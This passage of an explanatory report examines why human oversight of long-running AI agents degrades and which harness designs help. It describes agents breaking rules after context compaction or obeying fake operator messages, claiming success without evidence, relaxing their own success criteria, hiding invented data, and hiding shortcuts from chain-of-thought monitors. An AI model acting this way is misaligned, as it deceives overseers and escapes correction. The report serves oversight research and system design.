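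Experiments in the physical world fall somewhere in between. Ding and colleagues cite A-Lab, an automated laboratory that made dozens of inorganic compounds. Critics later questioned how it had identified them. A physical test is harder to game than a model's assessment, but someone still has to interpret the measurements.

Checking a result also does not check everything an agent writes about it. Some RIDAR tasks asked for mathematical objects, such as an efficient packing of circles in a rectangle, and software confirmed that each object was valid and recalculated its score. These runs still averaged 6 violations, compared with 17.6 in open-ended research. An agent can find a valid arrangement of circles, have its score confirmed, and still wrongly describe it as the best possible after searching only a small part of the alternatives.

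## Why human checking falls behind

A computer can check a formal proof, but a person still has to judge most of what long-running agents produce. That person may be a researcher approving commands, a colleague reading a report or a volunteer reviewing code for a public project. Agents can produce more than these people can check, and they may also take away the practice that makes people good at checking.

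### The irony of automation

Automation left people out of practice long before AI agents existed. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) discussed operators in industrial plants and on flight decks after automatic controls had taken over most of their work. Designers often automate a job because they consider the operator unreliable. They then leave the operator the tasks they could not automate, usually watching the system and taking over when it fails.

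Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can bring an industrial plant to a new setting in a few smooth actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has only watched the system run for months may perform like a novice. Operators also have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which makes the job harder than usual.

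Operators also need a current picture of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to form this picture, but someone responding to a sudden alarm has no time to do so.

Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Having them write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic controls can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until nobody can contain it. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely get to practise.

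A researcher who reviews the comparison of four training recipes on Friday is in a similar position. If agents have run every experiment for a year, the researcher has had little recent practice at spotting suspicious results. The agent's workarounds can also hide problems, such as a change to recipe B that does not appear in the final table.

The researcher has more time than the plant operator, who may have only seconds to respond. An agent can usually wait while someone reads its logs, although reading them will not restore a lost skill. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of three fields that depend heavily on technology, found that the ironies remained even though the technology had become faster and more reliable.

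### How agents make oversight harder

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and claims that "oversight degrades the overseer". This position paper draws on earlier research and reports no new experiments. (Mitchell here is Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, not Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute.)

One argument is that human checking falls behind partly because of how current agents are designed. The user wants to finish a task but also has to check whether each of the agent's steps is correct, safe and permitted. The evidence is scattered across the agent's plans, reasoning, tool use and exchanges with other agents, and it appears faster than anyone can read it. People also tend to accept automated suggestions even when the suggestions are wrong, and to agree with an answer they see before forming their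 own.

People cope with the work of checking agents by taking shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it would do and assumed that code which passed its tests was correct. Both shortcuts save time, but an agent can depart from its plan, and tests miss some faults that cause problems later.

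Careless approval could also affect the agents, because companies often use people's approvals to evaluate or train their models. If tired users approve plans that read smoothly, training may reward how a plan reads more than whether it is sound, which would make further careless approval more likely. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility and have not shown that it is happening.

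### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. After enough of these requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

Some invented numbers show how quickly the requests add up. Suppose one person supervises three agents, and each asks for permission 20 times an hour. Over an eight-hour day, that makes

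3 × 20 × 8 = 480 decisions.

If a person has to review 480 requests in an eight-hour day, spending 30 seconds on each takes four hours. Spending three seconds on each takes only 24 minutes, but three seconds is barely enough to recognise what kind of command the request contains. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, the person will see a dangerous one about every two days, among roughly a thousand harmless ones.

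Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off, and 62% of users have at some point turned them off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

An approval rate of 97% does not prove that people are careless, because most of the requests are probably harmless. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the test measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command.

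Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The person with three agents would reach 50 requests in less than an hour.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. People may be more careful with code they depend on. Those who reached 50 requests may also have been the fastest clickers from the start, which would make the effect of fatigue look larger than it was. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing manual approval with an automated check. Even so, a catch rate this low makes it hard to believe that a person who approves each action is reliably supervising the agent.

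Experienced users are less likely to approve an agent's actions one by one. According to Blockchain News's summary of Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The difference may reflect growing trust, but Anthropic notes that manual approval was the default, so some people may have taken time to switch to the setting they preferred.

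### More output than anyone can read

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. They conclude that human attention now limits what the agents can produce.

In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, a commentary on the study, software engineer Hochstein (2026) gives the time a person reading 250 words a minute would need to read everything their agents write in a week.

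| Group | Hours of reading per week |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

A week has only 168 hours. An engineer who spent 40 hours just reading could get through about 9% of the output, with no time left to check any of it. Supervising an agent well doesn't require reading every word, but someone has to decide which parts to read.

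Employees have responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", such as monitoring agents and building tools that show what the agents are doing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) puts the share of time employees spend managing agents at about 22%, more than double the share a year earlier. The figure comes from summaries of chats, so it probably misses time people spend reading without typing. According to Hochstein, the share is highest in the infrastructure group, at 29%.

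Some of this work is getting agents to manage other agents. Staff have had agents review each other's output, and have set up one agent to sort the requests of others. One engineer compared the agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger. These arrangements reduce the number of decisions that reach a person, but someone still has to check whether the sorting agent passes on the right ones.

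Waiting for people slows agents down, which also gives companies a reason to speed up approvals or remove them, whether or not the agents have become more reliable. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions occur because an agent is waiting for a person.

Anthropic sells the agents it studied. Bot Mutiny relays outside researchers' doubts about the report's framing and about Anthropic's motives for publishing it shortly before a possible stock-market listing. Anthropic is also an extreme case, so its figures are a poor guide to typical workplaces.

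### Whether overseers lose their skills

The evidence that people approve too readily is stronger than the evidence that supervising agents erodes their skills. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies that link heavy use of AI to weaker critical thinking, lower vigilance and loss of skill. In one, people who wrote essays with a language model had reduced brain connectivity. But that study concerned writing, and brain connectivity does not measure how well someone can spot an agent's mistakes.

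*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* explains that supervising Claude takes technical skills that relying on it too much may erode. For the study, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and held 53 interviews in 2025, according to *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025). One engineer said that when output comes so easily, "it gets harder and harder to actually take the time to learn something". These are engineers' assessments of their own abilities, which may be too high or too low.

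An experiment by Oertel and colleagues provides more direct evidence. People found fewer planted errors in a chatbot's code than in their own. However, the experiment tested how well they understood that code, not whether they had become worse programmers. A proper test of Bainbridge's argument would have people look for faults without help, repeat the test after they had supervised agents for months, and compare their results with those of a similar group that kept doing the work by hand.

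An organisation can also lose skills without anyone forgetting them, if new staff never acquire them. Bainbridge described a concern that automated plants depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Bot Mutiny reports that entry-level recruits fell from nearly 30% of Anthropic's technical hires to 9% after March 2025, a change the company attributes to AI. Hochstein points out that if software companies stop hiring junior engineers, they will eventually run out of senior ones. Companies rely on the judgement of senior engineers to check agents.

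### What Mitchell and colleagues propose

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to design agents around the person who supervises them. An interface could prompt users to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. Before users approve a risky action, it could prompt them to say what evidence would change their minds. It could also group related actions so that users judge a complete piece of work, and leave routine checks to software.

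Employers could also require breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have staff regularly do the underlying work without AI. The person who approves an agent's work should know the field and not benefit from approving it. Mitchell and colleagues would remove targets for the volume of output because they work against careful review.

They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them. Anthropic's experiment was in effect such a test, and it revealed a problem that approval rates alone could not. But Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. A company might avoid this by planting errors only occasionally and revealing them soon afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers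 could use the results against them.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because people have to authorise an agent's actions as a plan unfolds, whereas a search engine gives them a document to judge. They agree that clearer explanations and better logs would help, but argue that these won't be enough, because users rarely study explanations closely, explanations can be wrong, and no interface will fix an exhausting work schedule. They collected their remedies from earlier research and added a few of their own, but did not test them on people supervising agents. Early evidence also suggests that users dislike designs that reduce overreliance.

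### The case for fewer interventions

Asking people less often may improve oversight if the remaining questions are worth their attention. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan lets users decide the direction of the work, and they seem to take that decision seriously.

Experienced users let the agent approve its own actions more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. This suggests that many have moved from approving each step to watching for problems. However, not every interruption is supervision. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development*, people interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%.

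In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. Of the 116 commands the check missed, the testers rejected only 6, or about one in twenty. Adding human approval for every action therefore helps very little, at least when reviewers are as inattentive as these.

The check was less reliable on real mistakes. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic found that in the missed cases the check usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. It also blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, the person with three agents would face about two mistaken blocks a day instead of 480 decisions.

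Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety software had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose which method to use, and those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier tasks.

These results support automating routine approvals, but they don't show that people can stop checking. Anthropic says its automated check does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The check looks mainly for destructive or irreversible actions and for actions that reach outside the user's environment. It could easily approve deleting the deliberate repeats from the results database, because the user had asked for duplicates to be removed.

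An engineer described in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* runs three or four sessions at once with the automated check and looks in when needed. But when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he reads each review himself. This approach depends on people spending the time they save on the few decisions that need human review. If they use it to start more agents instead, those decisions may go unreviewed too.

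### The validation bottleneck in science

Institutions face the same shortage of attention on a larger scale. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) argues that agents are making scientific ideas easier to produce, while testing them remains slow and costly. Growing cells and running chemical reactions take time, and many scientists already struggle to get access to the facilities they need.

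Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month. If agents increase the number of plausible hypotheses proposed each month from 20 to 2,000, the share it can test falls from 50% to 0.5%. The extra hypotheses help only if somebody can tell which ten to test.

Agents may help with that choice too. Gary Peltz of Stanford University chose two existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, and Google's Co-Scientist agent chose three. In tests on human liver cells, two of the agent's three drugs worked and neither of Peltz's did. Five drugs are too few to show that the agent chooses better, and the example comes from Google itself. But if such results hold up, agents could make each laboratory test more useful, even as they add to the number of ideas waiting to be tested.

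In another of Google DeepMind's examples, the microbiologist José Penadés and his team had spent most of a decade working out how some superbugs spread resistance to antibiotics. After two days, the agent Co-Scientist ranked the same explanation first among five, without access to the team's unpublished result. It could have saved them years of searching, but its hypothesis would still have needed testing. Penadés knew it was right because his team had already done the experiments.

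Even in mathematics, where a computer can confirm a proof, people have to understand the result. Thang Luong, who leads one of Google DeepMind's mathematics projects, expects "proof indigestion", in which AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them.

Google DeepMind recommends opening more public laboratories to outside researchers and investing in automated ones, which are expensive and suit only some fields. It also suggests that students do some of their training without agents, to develop the judgement needed to use them. The company sells AI and would benefit if scientists used agents more, but the bottleneck it describes arises simply because agents can propose ideas faster than laboratories can test them.

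### More papers for the same reviewers

On 1 October 2026, arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, described the limit as a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose in October, to 42,152, then a record (*Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, Times Higher Education, 2026).

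Submissions rose by about 4% and might have risen further without the cap, so the increase does not prove that the cap failed. But the cap limits each person's submissions, so it cannot stop growth that comes from more people submitting.

Volume and low quality are separate problems. If 10% of 20,000 papers are poor, moderators have 2,000 to find. If submissions double with no change in quality, they have 4,000. A cap on submissions per person reduces volume without regard to quality, so it restricts a careful, productive author as much as someone posting fragments that an agent wrote.

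Clear, well-organised writing in a paper or grant application used to help reviewers because it was a sign of careful work. Google DeepMind cites James Wilsdon and Geraint Rees, who argue that this sign is no longer reliable. Some funders are looking for other signs, including the UK's Medical Research Council, which has brought back interviews for shortlisted applicants. Interviews are harder to delegate to an agent but take more of everyone's time.

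AI could also do some of the reviewing. Many organisations ban this, but Google DeepMind says it is widespread in secret and recommends first testing agents on objective tasks such as finding errors. Broader judgements are riskier. Epoch AI found that recent models preferred their own output to better work by people. In an older chemistry project that Ding and colleagues describe, GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work. Neither test involved real submissions to a journal or conference, but they suggest that using the same model to write and review papers would be a mistake, because the model may favour its own work.

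### The load on open-source maintainers

Maintainers of open-source software, many of them volunteers, decide which changes to accept into code that anyone can use. Agents have made it much easier to propose changes. Anthropic reports that business customers who use its automated check submit about 25% more changes. A company can assign more staff to review the extra changes, but a volunteer project usually can't.

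Reports of security flaws are piling up in the same way. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) covers a critical review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. Only about 4% of the total had a confirmed fix, though some of the others may have been recent or already under repair.

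Such reports can be accurate and still overwhelm the people who receive them. A volunteer who has five hours a week and needs half an hour for each report can check ten. If 20 genuine reports arrive every week, the backlog grows by ten a week. If half of the 20 are worthless, the volunteer also spends time proving them wrong. A good filter would solve the second case, but a backlog of genuine flaws will shrink only if more people work on it or agents supply repairs that take less time to check.

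## How agents can be designed to be checked and corrected

People cannot read everything that long-running agents produce, so developers have tried to build more of the checking into the harness. Some of these measures are already in use, and others are only proposals.

| Measure | What it decides | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and limits kept outside the context | What the agent still knows after compaction | Experiments on seven models |
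| Verification gates | Whether work counts as done | One small experiment |
| Limits and stopping rules | Whether the agent may continue | In use, but no separate test |
| Reversibility classes and rollback | Whether the agent may act without approval | Small recovery tests and replays of old runs |
| Runtime risk estimates | Whether to restrict or stop the agent | Proposal only |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | Whether a run needs a closer look | Experiments at OpenAI and Google |
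| Provenance records | Which evidence supports each claim | Mostly a proposal |

### Restoring the goal and limits after compaction

A harness can store an agent's rules in a protected place and put them back into the context after every compaction. Chen tested this method, calling it constraint pinning. The harness copies each rule word for word into a block that the summariser cannot change, then checks after each compaction that the rules are still there.

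With pinning, none of the seven models broke a rule, compared with a 30% violation rate after one compaction without pinning. The pinned text took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a typical history when a harness compacts it. Pinning did not make the agents too cautious either. Three models completed 99% of permitted requests, such as emailing a colleague inside the company, compared with 90% when the rule was just part of the full history.

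Pinning matters more in a long run, because without it the violation rate in Chen's tests rose to 78% after four rounds of compaction. The harness also matters. One memory component in AutoGen, a widely used toolkit for building agents, drops the oldest messages, and the model Chen tested with it broke the rule in all 20 runs.

A harness can pin a written rule, such as "do not email anyone outside the company", but not an expectation that nobody wrote down. Pinned rules are also still only text, and agents broke them in 17% of runs when a later message falsely announced that the operator had replaced them. Chen concludes that real changes to the rules should arrive through a separate channel that ordinary text cannot imitate.

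The goal needs the same protection as the limits, because a summary can also change the task, as happened in the inbox experiment. One remedy is to turn the request into files before work begins. According to AI Engineer (2026), a conference site, such a harness creates a list of features, a progress file and a code repository, and marks which features have passed their tests. An agent starting a new session can then check what remains to be done without relying on a summary. The agent has to update the progress file, but it should not be able to edit its own limits.

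Some harnesses go further and clear the context completely, then start a fresh agent from a handoff file. Anthropic did this because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit, even with compaction. A reset uses extra tokens and time, and the new agent loses whatever the handoff file leaves out. The early wrapping up largely disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5, so Anthropic dropped the resets. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* concludes more generally that harnesses contain assumptions about a model's weaknesses, and that these assumptions can go out of date when the model changes.

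### Gates that demand evidence

A verification gate is a check outside the agent that must pass before its work counts as done. Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, tested two such gates on small machine-learning jobs. (This is Ruiying Chen of Cornell University, not the Shiyang Chen who studied compaction.)

Before a job starts, the agent writes a contract that names the run, the files it will produce and the measurements it will report. An approval gate rejects contracts with missing fields, vague measurements or placeholders, and three reviewing agents must all agree to the contract. After the job, a verification gate checks in MLflow, a program that logs experiments, that the run exists and finished, that the files are there and that each measurement falls within the contract's range, if it sets one.

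| System | Tasks attempted | Tasks verified | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gates | 8 | 0 | 24 minutes |
| Verification gate only | 8 | 5 or 6 (the paper gives both) | 28 minutes |
| Both gates | 8 | 7, with 1 blocked | 26 minutes |

The agent without gates had instructions to criticise its own work but still claimed success on all eight tasks, and the checker found no evidence for any of these claims. With both gates, every claim of success had evidence, and the whole set of tasks took about 8% longer.

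The contrast probably exaggerates the benefit. Logging was optional without the gates, so a missing record may mean only that the agent did work without logging it. The tasks took two to eight minutes, and each system ran them once, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Repeated runs would have been informative because an agent may log its work on one attempt and not on the next, though Chen argues that one run is enough since a record either exists or does not.

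The value of the approval gate is less certain. Chen reports a 25% "hallucination rate" for the system with only a verification gate, but this counts two claims that that gate blocked, so neither would have reached a report. An approval gate can still save computing time by rejecting a bad contract before the job starts. It can also reject good work: it blocked one chart export because the contract contained a placeholder, although the system without an approval gate had completed and verified the same task.

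Both gates check that a finding has evidence, but not that it is right, so they would pass recipe C's inflated score. Catching leaked test data would take a different gate, such as one that retests the recipe on data the agent has never had access to. For software, the tests preserved from earlier tasks can serve as a gate.

Some work can't be tested automatically, so developers have a second agent judge it. An engineer at Anthropic had one agent build software and another evaluate it. Before each stage, the two agents agreed on the criteria for finished work, 27 of them in one case. The evaluator then clicked through the running program as a user would. An agent working alone built a game maker whose games did not respond to the controls. A system that added a planner and an evaluator produced a playable game, at more than 20 times the cost.

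At first, the evaluator found real faults but dismissed them as minor and approved the work. The engineer had to compare its decisions with their own and rewrite its instructions several times, and it still missed some bugs. When a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, did the work being evaluated, the evaluator was unnecessary for tasks the model could do reliably alone but still helped with harder ones. This is one developer's experience, not a controlled test, but it suggests reserving an expensive evaluator for work near the limit of what the model can do.

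### Limits on time, money and retries

A stopping rule prevents the agent from deciding for itself whether to continue. EviBound allows at most two retries in each phase. A phase ends when its gate passes, the retries run out or something essential fails, such as the logging server. Tasks that use up their retries go to a person.

A low cap on retries sacrifices little, because most of the benefit of retrying comes early. Suppose each attempt at an ordinary fault has a 50% chance of fixing it, and each attempt at a deliberate barrier has a 2% chance of finding an unauthorised way past it.

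| Attempts | Chance of fixing an ordinary fault | Chance of getting past a deliberate barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 18.3% |

Going from three attempts to ten adds about 12 percentage points to both chances. Real attempts are not independent, but a harness often cannot identify the kind of obstacle, so it makes sense to involve a person after a few failures. The harness should keep the count itself, because compaction can remove earlier failures from the agent's context. It should count failures per goal rather than per command, since an agent that slightly changes its command each time would otherwise never reach the cap.

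Retries become risky when an agent can use them to change the criteria for success. In EviBound, a measurement outside its permitted range sends the system back to revise the contract. One contract required eight measurements, but the training program did not produce three of them, and the system passed after cutting the list to five. That change was reasonable, but an agent could use the same process to relax its criteria after a disappointing result. A safer rule would let the agent change its work but require a person to approve any change to the criteria.

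A spending limit caps the cost of a run but does not ensure that the agent does enough work. In the two projects by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents left most of their budgets unspent. Agents also need an acceptable way to fail, because in tests by Yang and colleagues, pressure to finish made agents more likely to hide invented data. A report such as "No result, because the logs are missing" should count as a legitimate way to end a run.

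No experiment here measures the effect of limits alone. EviBound introduced retries together with gates, so its results do not show how much the limits contributed.

### Sorting actions by whether anyone can undo them

Limits stop an agent but do not undo what it has already done. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) therefore sorts an agent's tool calls into five classes by how well they can be reversed. R0 calls change nothing, R1 calls allow exact restoration, and R2 calls leave a small difference the owner has agreed to accept. R4, the least reversible class, includes sending content to outsiders and any call the classifier does not recognise. By default, a person must approve every call from R2 upwards.

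Exact restoration is possible only if the harness has a complete record of the earlier state, the agent or its user can write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A private file with a saved copy can meet all three conditions, but a published result cannot, as OpenAI found when its model posted to GitHub.

Some actions that cannot be reversed can still be compensated for. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of sending a cancellation message after a mistaken notification. Its proposed undo screen marks the steps it cannot reverse, so that users do not assume everything is back to normal. The idea of compensation comes from the saga pattern, a 1987 database method that pairs each step with another that counteracts it. According to *POLAR* (2026), a system called SagaLLM prepares these counteracting steps in advance and runs them in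 reverse order after a failure. Another system, STRATUS, saves a checkpoint for each group of actions and has an "undo agent" that reverses the group if it makes matters worse.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that a harness can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point, but can only partly reverse the agent's changes to the outside world. Cutting the context alone can cause new harm, because an agent with no record of sending an email may send it again. The harness therefore needs to keep a separate list of irreversible actions that remains when the context is cut.

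*Parallax* (2026) proposes taking a snapshot before every deletion, overwrite or configuration change, but acknowledges that snapshots do not cover sent emails or outside services. Even inside the system, restoring a snapshot can erase later work. When Waghmare and Sufi had a second writer edit a file after the agent, restoring the agent's snapshot brought back the original text and erased the second writer's work. Merging the versions saved both when the edits were in different paragraphs, but left overlapping edits unresolved. In a database test, removing a table that the agent had created also destroyed a row that someone had added later, though a simple before-and-after comparison would have shown a perfect recovery.

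*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) raises the same problem for agents working at the same time, because undoing one agent's actions may mean coordinating with the others. Staging the changes avoids some of this. The agent works on a separate copy, and its changes reach the live system in one step after a check. The changes can still conflict with other people's work, but the conflicts appear before any of that work is overwritten.

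Sorting by reversibility does little to reduce approval fatigue. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless recorded runs, and their system would have asked for approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. A simpler rule based on whether a call reads or writes would have required 1,895 approvals. The reversibility labels are also uncertain. Sufi reviewed 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI model's suggestions, and agreed with the project's draft labels on only 75. In most of the disagreements, Sufi placed the tool in a higher class.

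*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with persistent state, found only 27 that offered any form of rollback, and even fewer that could undo effects outside the system.

### Estimating whether risk is growing

Reversibility classes assess one call at a time, but an agent's behaviour can become riskier while each call stays within its permissions. Marín and Chaudhary propose a system called RiskGate to detect this. It allows an action x only if

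S(x) ≥ B(x) + ε

S(x) is an estimate of how well the agent can carry out the action, based on its past behaviour and results. B(x) is a cautious estimate of the risk that the action does not reveal on its own, and ε is a safety margin. The hidden risk has three parts:

B(x) = U(x) + SB(x) + RG(x)

U(x) rises as the agent's recent behaviour departs from its usual pattern. RiskGate measures this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), where p is the recent share of each kind of action and q is its usual share. Suppose 70% of an agent's actions are normally reads, 25% are writes and 5% are deletions. The divergence is about 0.001 if the shares move to 68%, 26% and 6%, but about 0.37 if they move to 40%, 30% and 30%, mostly because deletions increased.

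SB(x) covers unequal treatment of groups of people, which is more relevant to an agent that handles refunds than to one that trains models. RG(x) covers sequences of steps that mean something different together than they do individually. Marín and Chaudhary's example is five transfers of $4,800 to the same destination, which may be an attempt to stay below a reporting threshold.

Several checks run in turn, and each can tighten the restrictions but not loosen them. RiskGate also combines its estimates into an index between −1 and +1. It predicts when the agent will leave the safe region by extending the index's recent trend in a straight line. If the index fell from 0.6 to 0.4 over the last 100 actions, it would reach zero after another 200. The system can then restrict the agent early and, as a last resort, stop it completely.

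Marín and Chaudhary have written the software for this proposal and worked through how it would handle published failures, but they leave measuring its performance to later work. False alarms look likely in week-long projects, because an agent that reads data on Monday and writes a report on Friday will change its mix of actions for good reasons. Since the restrictions only tighten, several false alarms could leave the agent unable to finish. For a new kind of project, there is also no usual pattern to compare the agent's actions against.

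RiskGate could also miss real problems, such as an agent assigned to remove duplicates that deletes deliberate repeats at a steady rate. OpenAI's trajectory monitor assesses the purpose of an agent's actions, and Soto's rule requires reauthorisation when the task changes materially. A statistical score may be most useful for prompting a closer look, rather than for making a final decision.

### Why written reasoning helps and how training can spoil it

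A model's written reasoning can show why it is about to act. For example, two agents might issue the same command to delete a file, one because the file is a temporary copy and the other because the file makes a test fail. Their reasoning may reveal this difference before either agent does any damage.

OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, from March 2025, found that a weaker model could monitor a stronger one by reading its written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). The paper also tested penalising a model in training whenever the monitor found misconduct. A little of this training improved behaviour, but too much taught models to keep cheating while hiding their intent.

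A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it. If the monitor cannot tell the two apart, the model escapes the penalty either way, but it keeps any reward the shortcut earns only if it continues to use it.

Google's model safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes the same effect in a small training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's reasoning. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

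A monitor that caught every shortcut the model mentioned would therefore have caught about 89% of all shortcuts at the start but only 64% at the end. If the total number of shortcuts really grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The original run was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents that run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

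Developers who leave the reasoning alone give up a quick way to improve behaviour in order to keep a warning signal, a trade-off OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". The signal may weaken anyway. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors work at several competing AI companies, calls monitoring written reasoning a "fragile" opportunity. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) warns that different training methods, different data or larger models could erode it, and proposes tests to track any decline. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Google DeepMind's alignment researchers say they have invested heavily in this kind of monitoring but think it important to prepare for losing it. Where a harness can check the files or results themselves, it should therefore not depend on written reasoning.

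### Linking each claim to its evidence

A provenance record links a claim to the data, code and actions that produced it. Most harnesses already keep logs, but Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that a log shows what an agent did, not which result supports which sentence. They describe an AI research system that had to make training cheaper without losing accuracy. Its method raised both accuracy and cost, yet the system claimed "improved training efficiency" in its paper, even though it had recorded both results. Requiring the system to link the word "efficiency" to a measurement of cost would have exposed the contradiction.

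Rasheed and colleagues propose a searchable network that links claims to the evidence for and against them. Software would check the links while the agent writes rather than after publication. They would judge such records by how many claims have a link, whether the linked evidence supports the claim, whether contradictions are visible and how much effort an audit takes. They have not tested whether agents with these records produce more reliable reports.

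The closest test is the number-checking program by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, which could certify only a minority of the numbers that a person could trace. Interpretations, such as a claim that one method is more efficient, are harder to check than numbers.

Some earlier automated research systems did keep such records. Ding and colleagues note that the "Robot Scientist" systems, which studied yeast genetics two decades ago, logged their hypotheses and the origin of their results in machine-readable form. Those systems worked on a narrow set of questions, while a modern agent can write almost anything in its report.

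Ideally, the harness creates the links as the work happens, because an agent that adds them at the end can attach a real number to the wrong experiment. Even a perfect record cannot fix a badly designed experiment, although it makes the flaw easier to find.

### A week of data analysis

Suppose the team with the four training recipes began filtering low-quality text out of its training data two years ago. The team now asks an agent to estimate from the results database how much the filter reduced error rates, and to report by Friday.

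| Stage | What the agent does | What the harness or a person checks |
|---|---|---|
| Before the start | Proposes a comparison | A researcher approves the comparison, the criteria for success and the definition of a duplicate |
| Monday | Works on a copy of the database and marks duplicates without deleting them | The row counts add up, and the spread of published results has not changed |
| Tuesday and Wednesday | Tries several analyses | The harness restores the question and limits after each compaction, counts retries and spending, and flags requests for new access |
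| Thursday | Submits its code and results | A separate process reruns the code on a fresh copy and compares every number |
| Friday | Writes the report | Software checks the link behind each claim, and a researcher approves the report before it leaves the team |

If the agent marks 3,000 deliberate repeats as duplicates on Monday, the spread of the published results changes, and the change fails the gate. Clearing the marks undoes the mistake, so nobody has to restore any data. On Wednesday, if compaction drops the instruction to compare only models of the same size, the harness puts it back. Thursday's rerun fails if the result depends on a temporary file that the agent changed by hand. Friday's record also lists every analysis the agent tried, so a reader can see whether the report presents the best of 20.

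Nobody has tested this combination, and it would still miss some errors. For example, if the team switched to a better training method in the same month that it introduced the filter, the agent would credit the filter with an improvement that came from both. The checks would not catch this, because the code would rerun correctly, every claim would have a link and the risk score would stay flat. Someone who remembers the switch could catch the mistake when approving the comparison, before the agent spends any of its budget.

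## Who sets the limits and who answers for the outcome

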